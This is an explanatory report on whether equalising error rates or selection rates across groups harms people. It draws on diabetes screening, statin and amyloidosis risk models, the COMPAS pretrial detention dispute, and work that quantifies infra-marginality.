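The worked example used invented patients, and real patients' risks are more evenly spread. Researchers have examined how parity affects a real screening rule for diabetes, and have imposed parity on models trained on the records of millions of patients.

### A screening rule for diabetes

A blood test can find diabetes early enough to prevent some of its worst effects, but it takes time, causes some discomfort and doesn't benefit people without the disease. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider what would happen if doctors had to test equal shares of Asian and White Americans. They use a national health survey of about 15,000 US adults aged 18 to 70 to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, race and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). The method comes from Aggarwal and colleagues (2022),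 who drew on official US recommendations to suggest testing everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%.

About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans in the data have diabetes. Using other predictors would change the shapes of the two groups' risk distributions but could not make them match, because each distribution's mean equals its group's base rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

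| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 110 | 90 |
| People tested with a single threshold of 1.5% | 810 | 690 |
| False positive rate | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold needed to test 750 people | 2.2% | 1% |
| People whose decision changes | 60 lose the test | 60 gain the test |
| People with diabetes among those 60 | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

The single 1.5% risk threshold violates both demographic parity and false positive rate parity. Each group's false positive rate is close to the share of the group tested, because about nine in ten people in each group don't have diabetes. Testing 75% of both groups would satisfy demographic parity, but Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would miss a worthwhile test, and White Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would have a test that isn't worthwhile for them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude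 that parity would harm members of both groups.

Equalising the rates clearly does harm, but the average harm is very small. A threshold of 1.5% implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times the burden of the test. For an Asian American at 2.2% risk, the expected benefit of treatment is about one and a half times the burden of the test, so missing the test is, on average, a net loss equal to half the burden of a blood test. Everyone else who misses the test loses less. A White American at 1% risk is tested for an expected benefit only two-thirds as large as the burden. In each group, these losses add up to at most about half a percent of the total value of screening. They are unevenly shared, since the one Asian American in the 60 who has diabetes misses the chance of early treatment.

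Nobody knows the right threshold precisely enough to be sure whether people this close to it should be tested. Elsewhere in the paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suppose for illustration that early treatment is worth 50 times the burden of the test, which would put the threshold at 2%. Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2% would then be better off without the test, so parity would benefit them slightly.

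Equal opportunity would change even less. At most 3 of the 190 Asian Americans and 5 of the 310 White Americans below the 1.5% threshold have diabetes. The true positive rates are therefore at least 97% for Asian Americans and 94% for White Americans, and can differ by only a few percentage points. When a test is cheap enough to offer to most people, nearly everyone with the disease is tested under a single threshold.

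### Why medicine is the cleanest case

In diabetes screening, the same person bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit of treatment. The threshold is the level of risk at which the test becomes worthwhile for that person, so a doctor who moves it to equalise rates between groups makes a worse decision, on average, for the patient. Lending and bail differ because a bank sets its threshold to protect itself and a judge sets one to protect the public, so moving either threshold may benefit the borrower or the defendant.

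Other patients don't gain from the change either. Clinics could in principle test everyone, so leaving one patient untested doesn't free up a test for someone sicker. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast this with college admissions, where places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. They also treat infectious diseases as a separate case, because screening or vaccinating one person affects the health of others.

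The right threshold is different for patients who find the test more of a burden or who benefit less from treatment. But adjusting thresholds to reflect each patient's burdens and benefits would not necessarily equalise the rates between groups.

### Leaving race out of the model

In the diabetes data, estimating risk without using race harms Asian patients more than demographic parity does, even though many people would find it fairer. At the same age and BMI, Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients, so a model that uses only age and BMI underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that when doctors apply a threshold of 1.5% to these race-blind estimates, they in effect test White patients above a true risk of about 1% and Asian patients above about 3%.

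*Designing equitable algorithms* reports that under a race-blind rule, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a test whose expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The race-aware rule tests 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Subtracting 14 points from the first figure and adding 9 to the second gives testing rates of roughly 67% and 78% under the race-blind rule. Asian Americans would then be less likely to be tested than White Americans, even though they have a higher rate of diabetes.

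Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When race helps to predict the disease, patients with the same race-blind score have different true risks. Near the threshold, some should have the test and others should not, but a race-blind rule has to treat them alike, so it cannot be the best rule. The proof requires that race adds some information at every score and that some patients are near the threshold. It does not show that the loss is large.

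The loss may be modest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, citing Coots and colleagues (2023), write that it "is not always as large as one might expect". The diabetes figures suggest why. An Asian patient at 3% risk who misses the test loses, on average, the equivalent of one test's burden, and other affected patients lose less. Even if the affected 14% of Asian patients all lost that much, their total loss would be about 2% of the value of screening to the group.

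A loss of this size has to be weighed against the drawbacks of using race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that race-specific risk scores could encourage doctors and the public to believe in inherent differences between races, when the differences in diabetes risk probably reflect a complex mix of environmental and genetic factors. They accept that a race-blind model is sometimes the better choice overall. However, such a model does not hold everyone to the same standard of risk.

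### Fairness penalties in hospital models

The diabetes example shows what parity would do if doctors moved the thresholds by hand. Developers often build parity into the model instead, by penalising differences between the groups' scores during training. The weight of the penalty determines how much accuracy the model loses to make the scores match. Because the penalty changes the risk estimates, a hospital that applies one threshold to all the scores may be using a different threshold on true risk for each group, even though no one chose those thresholds.

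Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. For each combination, they trained neural networks with six kinds of penalty, each at ten weights. The data covered about 199,000 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8 million from a US insurance database and 26,000 from intensive care units in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and the attributes were age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

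They judged the models partly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With few exceptions, heavier penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity made predictions worse for every group. The predicted probabilities also generally became less accurate.

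Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. Some hardly changed the models' performance, and a few improved it for some groups. In the Stanford model for readmission, a demographic parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66, the lowest of any racial group, to 0.69. This is a counterexample to the idea that parity must make predictions worse for everyone, but it rests on little data, since the test set was a tenth of the patients and contained only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted.

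Penalties did not always produce parity. The readmission model violated equal opportunity between the sexes slightly more with the heaviest equal opportunity penalty than with no penalty. Pfohl and colleagues note that a penalty may reduce accuracy more than other ways of imposing the same constraint.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. It can drop slightly without changing anyone's treatment, and it can stay the same while the model's scores are so distorted that many patients end up on the wrong side of a threshold. To find out whether parity harms patients, researchers have to choose a treatment and calculate how much the resulting decisions benefit or harm patients.

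### Statins and net benefit

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, examined this question for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. US guidelines recommend basing the decision to start statins on a patient's risk of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease over the next ten years. In these guidelines, intermediate risk starts at 7.5% and high risk at 20%. The study used insurance records from 2007 to 2019 for people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had not taken statins. It adjusted for the many people whose records covered less than ten years.

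Pfohl and colleagues measured success by net benefit, which is the good that a set of decisions does minus the harm, on a single scale. They assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by 27.5%, so treating 100 people at 7.5% risk prevents about two heart attacks or strokes. If 7.5% is the right threshold for treatment, the benefit and burden are equal at that risk, so the burden of treating 100 people is as bad as about two events. Treating 100 people at 20% risk prevents 5.5 events, for a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 3.4 events. Treating 100 people at 4% risk prevents only 1.1, for a net harm equivalent to about one event.

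Without an equalized odds penalty, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients had the lowest, in line with how common the outcome was in each group. Adding the penalty shrank these gaps. A heavy penalty clearly reduced net benefit in all five racial and ethnic categories, including those with the most disease, at both the 7.5% and 20% thresholds.

The heavy penalty pulled everyone's estimated risk towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Most of the lost net benefit came from the resulting errors about who was above the threshold, and a smaller part came from ranking patients less accurately by risk. Pfohl and colleagues could recover most of the loss by adjusting the thresholds to match the patients' actual risks, but the differences in error rates then returned and were at least as large as they had been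 without any penalty.

Light penalties did little or no harm, and at the 20% threshold they may have raised net benefit, because the original model somewhat overestimated risk and a light penalty happened to correct this. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds for such errors, no penalty gave any group more net benefit than the original model. Neither did several other training methods meant to help groups for which the model predicted poorly.

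When a constraint distorts the scores in these results, a score of 7.5% no longer corresponds to a 7.5% risk, so a guideline's threshold no longer marks the intended level of risk. On this kind of distortion, Pfohl and colleagues cite *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines* (Foryciarz et al., 2021), an earlier study of the same treatment decision.

The statin study calculated the harm from models that were never used to decide anyone's treatment. The results depend on statins reducing risk by the same proportion in every group, and on insurance records capturing heart disease equally well in every group. The heaviest penalties are also more extreme than a hospital would probably choose. Despite these limits, the study is better evidence than the diabetes example that enforcing parity can do substantial harm, because the penalties moved some patients' scores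 far from their true risks.

### What clinical researchers test for now

Clinical researchers still use parity of error rates as a test of fairness. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, calls equalized odds a practical way to identify disparities. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (Ahmed, Okesanya and colleagues, 2025) recommends that models be routinely audited for bias and that developers disclose fairness metrics. The concern is that a model that performs worse for one group can lead to worse outcomes for that group, as *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* points out.

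Measuring error rates is harmless, and a large gap between groups is a good reason to look for a fault in the model or the data. But developers can harm patients if they treat the gap itself as the fault and move thresholds until it closes. For example, Ahmed and colleagues mention with approval recent clinical audits that reduced false negative rates by changing thresholds. Whether such a change helps patients depends on whether the old threshold was wrong for them, and we can't determine that from a false negative rate.

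An audit of models for detecting a heart disease shows how much depends on the choice of criterion. In transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle. Doctors often miss it, particularly in Black patients. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested several models on 3,368 patients with heart failure, 176 of whom had the disease. About 20% of the Black patients had it, compared with 4% of the White patients. These are the results for the model that ranked patients best, which reads ultrasound videos of the heart:

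| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 20% | 4% |
| True positive rate | 88% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 8% |
| Share flagged (calculated from the rows above) | about 32% | about 11% |

Hourmozdi and colleagues prioritized equal opportunity, because missed diagnoses are the main problem for Black patients, and concluded that the risk of harm from racial bias was low. The model would have failed a test of equalized odds, since its false positive rate is more than twice as high for Black patients. Demographic parity would have been dangerous, because if the model could flag only 11% of Black patients, it would miss at least 9 of every 20 with the disease, even if it ranked them perfectly, compared with the 2 or 3 it currently misses.

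A single threshold could produce both the gap in false positive rates and the gap in disease rates among flagged patients, because the groups' base rates differ fivefold. The first gap might suggest that the model flags Black patients too readily, and the second the opposite, since the Black patients it flags have the disease almost twice as often as the White patients it flags. Both rates are infra-marginal statistics, so an auditor would have to compare patients with similar scores to find out whether the threshold is equally strict for both groups.

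A gap in error rates sometimes accompanies a real fault. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, a review of AI in heart disease, cites as an example of bias a study of 109,490 patients in which models had lower true positive rates for women than for men and tended to underestimate women's risk. The lower true positive rate could simply reflect a lower base rate among women. The underestimated risk is much stronger evidence of harm, because it means some women go untreated at a risk level at which men are treated. The remedy is to correct the estimates for women. That may narrow the gap in true positive rates, but there is no reason to expect it to close.

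Guidance increasingly recommends evidence of this kind alongside parity measures. *TRIAGE* also recommends checking calibration and net benefit, as does *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a review of models for complications such as heart attack and stroke. In the statin study, Pfohl and colleagues go further and argue that developers should aim for a well-calibrated model that predicts accurately for every group, then set the threshold according to the benefits and harms of treatment. Researchers still propose new parity measures, however. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures based on how well a model ranks a group's members relative to the wider population.

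*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes replacing parity with a different approach, which is to calculate each group's net benefit before and after a model comes into use and try to raise it for the group where it is lowest. When there is enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, this approach does not conflict with doing the most good overall. When treatment is scarce, the treatment threshold has to rise above the clinically ideal level, and the paper suggests keeping it closer to that level for the most underserved groups.

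The group with the lowest net benefit may be healthier, with less to gain from treatment, rather than underserved. In the worked example, treating everyone above 20% risk was worth 22.5 units in the advantaged group A and 70 in group B, because more members of B were ill. If there were only enough treatment for 250 people, the most beneficial choice would be to treat everyone at 50% risk, which is worth 15 units in A and 60 in B. Raising A's figure would mean taking treatment from members of B at 50% risk and giving it to members of A at 25%. A group's net benefit is an average over all its members, so comparing it between groups raises the same problem as comparing error rates. Comparing the same group's net benefit under different rules avoids this problem.

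## What happens to defendants when error rates are equalised?

Pretrial detention burdens the defendant to protect other people. Moving a threshold to equalise rates therefore makes some people worse off and others better off, and anyone who claims that parity does harm has to say who is harmed. Most of the evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, where a dispute about a risk score called COMPAS began in 2016.

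### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, a 2016 article for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that the software was biased against black people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) notes that the article helped to propel research on algorithmic fairness.

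For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained two years of COMPAS scores, matched them to later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
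|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among those scored low | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score, and white reoffenders were far more likely than black reoffenders to have a low one. Northpointe replied that these rates are a flawed measure of fairness and preferred to compare the last two rows, which show whether a label means the same thing for both races. The rates in those rows are only roughly equal across races, but rearrest rates at individual scores are closer.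 Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants who scored 7 were arrested again.

Both sides' figures come from the same counts, and a simple identity connects them. If *b* is a group's base rate and *p* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then:

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. Suppose COMPAS had worked identically for both groups, with 61% of flagged people reoffending and a true positive rate of 65%. The false positive rates would still have differed, at 44% and 27%, because the first factor is the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, which depends only on the base rate. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have both the equal error rates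 ProPublica wanted and the equal predictive values Northpointe wanted.

ProPublica also pointed out that, among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record of reoffending, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. But COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, so people who match on a few may still differ in risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both sides' tests because all of these percentages are infra-marginal statistics. They focus on violent crime, partly because arrests for minor offences are a more biased measure of what people have done. In the Broward data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were newly arrested for a violent offence. The gap depends on which defendants an analyst includes. ProPublica's table for violent offences, which covers more people, implies 14% and 9%. With base rates this far apart, a single threshold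 will almost certainly produce unequal error rates.

### What each constraint costs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the Broward records to estimate what would happen if courts had to equalise the rates. They chose each rule to maximise the number of violent crimes prevented, minus a fixed cost for each person detained, subject to the fairness requirement. They prove that fixing the number of people detained instead leads to the same rules. In the data, they therefore had every rule detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored medium or high, so the rules differed only in whom they detained.

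The sample was 3,377 black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues built their own model of violent reoffending, which left out race and predicted slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. Adding race didn't improve the model, so leaving it out seems to lose little accuracy here, unlike in diabetes screening.

With a single threshold, this model would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then imposed three constraints, one at a time: demographic parity, false positive rate parity, and equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions. They fitted the model and thresholds on 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random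 splits.

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime | Low-risk people detained per 1,000 defendants | Extra violent reoffenders per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% | 51 | about 6 |
| False positive rate parity | 14% | 7% | 42 | about 4 |
| Equal rates for similar conviction records | 10% | 4% | 30 | 2 or 3 |

The first two columns of figures are the study's results. The others convert those results into numbers of people, using the 30% detention rate and the county's rates of violent rearrest. Together, these rates imply that about 63 of every 1,000 defendants would go free under the single threshold and then reoffend violently. Because the total number of detainees stays the same, one higher-risk person goes free for each low-risk person jailed under a constraint.

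Here, "low-risk" describes anyone the single threshold would release, including people just below it. "Higher-risk" is also relative, since the county's figures imply that about two-thirds of the people detained under the single threshold would not have been rearrested for a violent crime if released.

The objective also treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, cite evidence that even short exposure to the criminal justice system makes people more likely to reoffend. If so, detaining more low-risk people could lead to crimes that the estimates don't include.

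### How far the thresholds move

Corbett-Davies and Goel give the thresholds that parity would require in Broward County if the single threshold were a 25% risk of violent reoffending.

| Rule | Threshold for white defendants | Threshold for black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate parity | 17% | 31% |
| Demographic parity | 16% | 31% |

The paper's text gives the figures the other way round, with the lower thresholds for black defendants. This must be a slip, because a single threshold already detains a larger share of black defendants, and lowering it for them while raising it for white defendants would widen the gap. The paper's next sentences also make sense only if the lower figure is the white threshold. The 2017 study illustrates the same kind of rule with thresholds of 10% for white defendants and 20% for black defendants.

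The two kinds of parity need almost the same thresholds because, as with diabetes, most people in either group don't have the outcome.

A threshold of 25% implies that preventing one violent crime is worth four detentions. Detaining a white defendant at 16% risk prevents 0.16 crimes on average, which is worth 0.64 detentions, so the net loss is about a third of a detention. Releasing a black defendant at 31% risk gives a net loss of about a quarter of a detention. For everyone else whose decision changes, the risk is nearer to 25% and the net loss is smaller.

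These net losses are modest, but a white defendant jailed at 16% risk bears the full burden of detention, while other people receive the benefit of 0.64 that offsets most of it.

### Who is harmed?

The newly detained white defendants are worse off. Under demographic parity they make up about 51 of every 1,000 defendants, and with the thresholds above, about four in five of them would not have had a violent rearrest. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite research finding that detention before trial also makes a conviction more likely, lengthens sentences and reduces a person's chances of finding work.

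The newly released black defendants are better off because they all avoid jail. Their risk of violent rearrest is between 25% and 31%, so roughly seven in ten of them would not be rearrested for a violent crime. Releasing them harms the victims of the remaining defendants, who would be.

Corbett-Davies and Goel nonetheless write that parity can harm members of every group. For detention, this claim depends on who the victims of crime are. Citing crime statistics, they note that in most violent crimes the victim knows the offender, and that there is evidence that most violent crime is between people of the same race. Detaining a dangerous defendant therefore mostly benefits the defendant's own community. If communities bear both the harms and the benefits of these decisions, and those are about equal for everyone, the single threshold is best for each community taken separately.

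Even if most victims belong to the defendant's community, that community may not lose on balance from a release. Take a black defendant at 28% risk, near the middle of the range that parity would release. Releasing this person spares the community one detention but exposes it to an expected 0.28 violent crimes, equivalent to 1.12 detentions, if all the victims belong to it. The community then loses slightly on balance. If a fifth of the harm fell on outsiders, the community's share would be equivalent to 0.90 detentions, and it would gain from the release. It breaks even when it bears about 89% of the harm. That figure assumes that the community also bears the whole burden of detention. If outsiders share that burden, for example by paying for the jail through taxes, a smaller share of the harm would be enough to make the release a net loss for the community.

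This doubt does not apply to the white defendants. Wherever the victims live, the crime prevented by detaining a white defendant at 20% risk would do at most 0.8 times as much harm as the detention itself.

The harm to black communities also depends on 25% being the right threshold. If preventing a violent crime is worth only three detentions, the threshold should be 33%, and courts should release everyone with a risk between 25% and 31% even without parity. Parity would then correct decisions for black defendants but make decisions for white defendants even worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining black defendants may also do more social harm than detaining white defendants, which would change the balance of harms and benefits.

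Equalising rates doesn't have to put anyone new in jail. In the study, one defendant is detained for each one released because the overall detention rate is held at 30%. A court could instead raise only the threshold for black defendants until it detained 18% of them, the same as the white rate. That would free more than one in five black defendants, including many with a risk above 31%, and all the harm would fall on possible victims. So in this example, whether innocent white defendants are harmed depends on how the court equalises the rates.

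Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the harm from mistakes while keeping a single threshold. Courts could collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. The last two would help the many detainees of both races who would not have reoffended, most of whom would stay detained if courts only equalised error rates.

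### Equal rates from worse predictions

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward data to show that a decision maker could respond to a requirement for equal error rates by making its risk estimates worse for the group with more errors. Hardt and colleagues had hoped the requirement would push decision makers to collect better data about that group. The risk estimates started out about equally informative for both races, with an AUC of roughly 0.7, although the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the estimates for black defendants worse in small steps, each time taking a larger set of low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in it the set's average risk, as though the model had lost the information that told them apart.

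A small example shows why this lowers the false positive rate. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 10% risk of reoffending and another 100 each have a 32% risk. A judge with a 25% threshold detains the second hundred, 68 of whom would not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 68 out of 158, or 43%. If the model can't tell the two sets apart, all 200 people get a score of 21%, so the judge releases everyone and the false positive rate falls to zero.

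In the Broward data, the two races' false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, which meant the model ranked them by risk not much better than a coin toss would. The black defendants who were still detained were "simply unlucky", as Corbett-Davies and Goel put it, rather than the riskiest.

Blurring the scores lowers the false positive rate because the average risk among black defendants, 21%, is below the 25% threshold, so blurring pulls some people's scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 15%, blurring could instead push low-risk people above it and raise the false positive rate. The experiment shows that an auditor who checks only false positive rates could mistake a worse model for a fairer one, but not that worse predictions always bring the rates closer to parity.

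A calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem either, since people who share a blurred score do reoffend at that rate on average. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues describe how a malicious official could exploit this to favour white defendants. Suppose 20% of each race reoffends and the official detains anyone scored above 30%. The official uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. Every score is accurate on average, but the only people detained are the black defendants scored at 40%.

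A false positive rate can also fall because police arrest more harmless people. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging people with minor drug offences, most of them black people who pose little risk of violence, and that judges release all of these new defendants before trial. The number of harmless black defendants in jail stays the same while the total number of them grows, so the false positive rate for black defendants drops.

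In the 2017 study, the single threshold detained 320 of every 1,000 black defendants who would not reoffend violently. To bring that rate down to the white rate of 14%, police would have to arrest about 1,290 more harmless black people for each 1,000 already in the system. The two groups' false positive rates would then be equal, but the number of harmless black people under arrest would have more than doubled. The example is hypothetical, and no one has proposed such a policy. It shows why a false positive rate should not be read as a measure of how well a group is faring.

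### Scores that overstate women's risk

Comparing people with similar scores shows that COMPAS holds women to a stricter standard than men in Broward County. ProPublica found that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5, and this two-point difference persists across the scale.

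This happens because the score ignores sex, while women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A judge who applies one cut-off to these scores therefore holds women to a lower threshold of true risk, and may detain a woman while releasing a more dangerous man. Some judges reportedly adjust for this mentally.

Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate. Northpointe sold a version for women, but ProPublica reported that Broward County didn't use it. If its estimates took sex into account, a court could detain fewer people, particularly women, and prevent as much crime.

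### Idaho's bill and later practice

Three years after ProPublica's article, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), as introduced, would have banned any pretrial risk algorithm until tests had shown it to be "free of bias". The algorithm would have had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people inside and outside each legally protected class, and its "rate of error" would have had to be balanced between them.

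The bill's wording is loose enough that the same tool could pass or fail. If it refers to overall error rates, COMPAS comes close to passing, since ProPublica's counts give 36% for black defendants and 33% for white defendants. If it requires that flagged people in each group reoffend equally often and that false positive and false negative rates also match, then by the identity above, no imperfect tool can pass where base rates differ, and the bill would in effect have banned such tools there.

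Opponents worried that strict rules on bias would obstruct efforts to reduce jail populations with these tools. The bill's sponsor, the Republican state representative Greg Chaney, told MuckRock that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones (*Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*). Legislators still removed the test. The final text, *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), requires builders and users to open the tool's data and validation records to the public, and lets defendants inspect the calculations behind their own scores. It took effect on 1 July 2019, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

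Other critics doubted that the predictions were good enough to use at all. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) calls them "very weak guesses about the future" with a veneer of scientific objectivity. NAPSA, the national association of pretrial agencies, continued to support the tools on certain conditions. Its *Pretrial Assessments* recommends tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated, and quotes criticism of the secrecy around how COMPAS works.

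Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite surveys from 2019 and 2020 in which about half of US jurisdictions reported using one of these tools and two-thirds of the population lived where courts used one. But judges often depart from the tools' recommendations. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues studied the records of 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia, where the state's tool recommended detaining 13% and judges detained 52%. Equalising a tool's error rates may therefore do little to equalise the error rates of a court's decisions.

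The Virginia study also shows that researchers still treat unequal error rates as evidence of bias. It estimates that, among defendants who would have appeared in court and not reoffended, judges detained 51.4% of those who were Black and 39.7% of those who were white. These are false positive rates, so the gap could arise even if judges applied the same threshold to everyone. The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model, because the records don't show which defendants went on to reoffend or miss court.

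Some local evaluations come closer to measuring risk at the margin. Since 2016, McLean County, Illinois, has used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) examines scores and failure rates by race, and uses moderated regression to test whether the link between score and outcome differs between groups. A difference would mean that the same score stands for different risks in different groups, as it does for men and women in Broward County.

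## How can the harm be measured, and how large is it?

The diabetes and detention studies each estimated how many people's decisions parity would change in a single setting. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) turned this count into a measure that works for any classifier. In its experiments on real data, imposing group fairness changed nearly half of all decisions in one dataset and nearly 70% in another. Most of that change probably came from the algorithm used, because other methods achieve parity with far fewer changes.

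### Counting changed decisions

Biswas and colleagues measured the degree of infra-marginality, which earlier work had treated as something a classifier either has or lacks. Suppose *f* is the decision a person would get from a single threshold τ on true risk, which is 1 if their risk is above τ and 0 otherwise, and *C* is the classifier's decision. The degree of infra-marginality, η, is the average of |*C* − *f*|, or the share of people for whom the two decisions differ. In the treatment example, false positive rate parity changed 161 of 2,000 decisions, so η was about 8%.

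The definition of η doesn't refer to groups, so researchers can calculate it for any set of people, including people no constraint protects. But η only measures how many people are harmed, not how much each of them loses.

### The link with accuracy

The main theorem in the paper connects η to a classifier's error rate, the share of people whose outcome it predicts wrongly. The two can differ by at most δ:

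error rate − δ ≤ η ≤ error rate + δ

Biswas and colleagues define δ as the average distance between a person's risk and their single-threshold decision, |risk − *f*|. This is also the single threshold's error rate. For example, if the rule selects someone at 70% risk (*f* = 1), the distance is 0.3, which is also the chance that the decision is wrong.

Both bounds follow from comparing each person's classifier decision *C*, single-threshold decision *f* and actual outcome *y*, which are all either 0 or 1. If *C* and *f* differ, one of them must differ from *y*. So the share of people for whom *C* and *f* differ is at most the sum of the classifier's and the single threshold's error rates, which is the upper bound. Similarly, if *C* differs from *y*, then either *C* differs from *f* or *f* differs from *y*. The classifier's error rate is therefore at most η + δ, which gives the lower bound.

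The same argument applies within each group, using that group's own error rate and δ. Biswas and colleagues conclude that developers can limit infra-marginality by raising accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy, instead of equalising accuracy across groups.

The theorem is informative only when δ is small, which requires most people's outcomes to be nearly certain. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the threshold is 50%, δ is 25%. A classifier with a 30% error rate could have an η anywhere from 5% to 55%. In an extreme case where everyone's risk is either 49% or 51%, a classifier that reversed every single-threshold decision would have an η of 100%, but its error rate would be only 51%, compared with 49% for the single-threshold classifier.

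One of the paper's simulated datasets, S1, has this problem. Its δ is 0.38 and the reported error rate is 30%, so the theorem allows any η from 0 to 68%. The two figures also seem incompatible. Applying a single 50% threshold means always predicting the likelier outcome, so δ is the lowest expected error rate any classifier can achieve. An error rate eight points lower would be extremely unlikely in a sample of 10,000 people.

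### When accuracy is the wrong goal

High accuracy implies good decisions only if the right threshold is near 50%. The theorem holds for any threshold, but the paper's simulations and its two propositions about when δ is small use 50%.

In diabetes screening, a developer who trusted the link between accuracy and infra-marginality would choose the worse rule. The most accurate rule tests only people who are more likely than not to have diabetes, which is almost nobody. Among Asian Americans, 11% of whom have the disease, its error rate is about 11%. The single threshold of 1.5% has an error rate of about 70%, because most of the people it tests are healthy. But it is better for patients, since a missed case does far more harm than a needless blood test. The most accurate rule differs from the single threshold for about 81% of Asian Americans, the highest η that the theorem allows.

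The remedy is to weight each type of error by the harm it does. A classifier that minimises the weighted errors applies a single risk threshold to everyone, provided its risk estimates are right.

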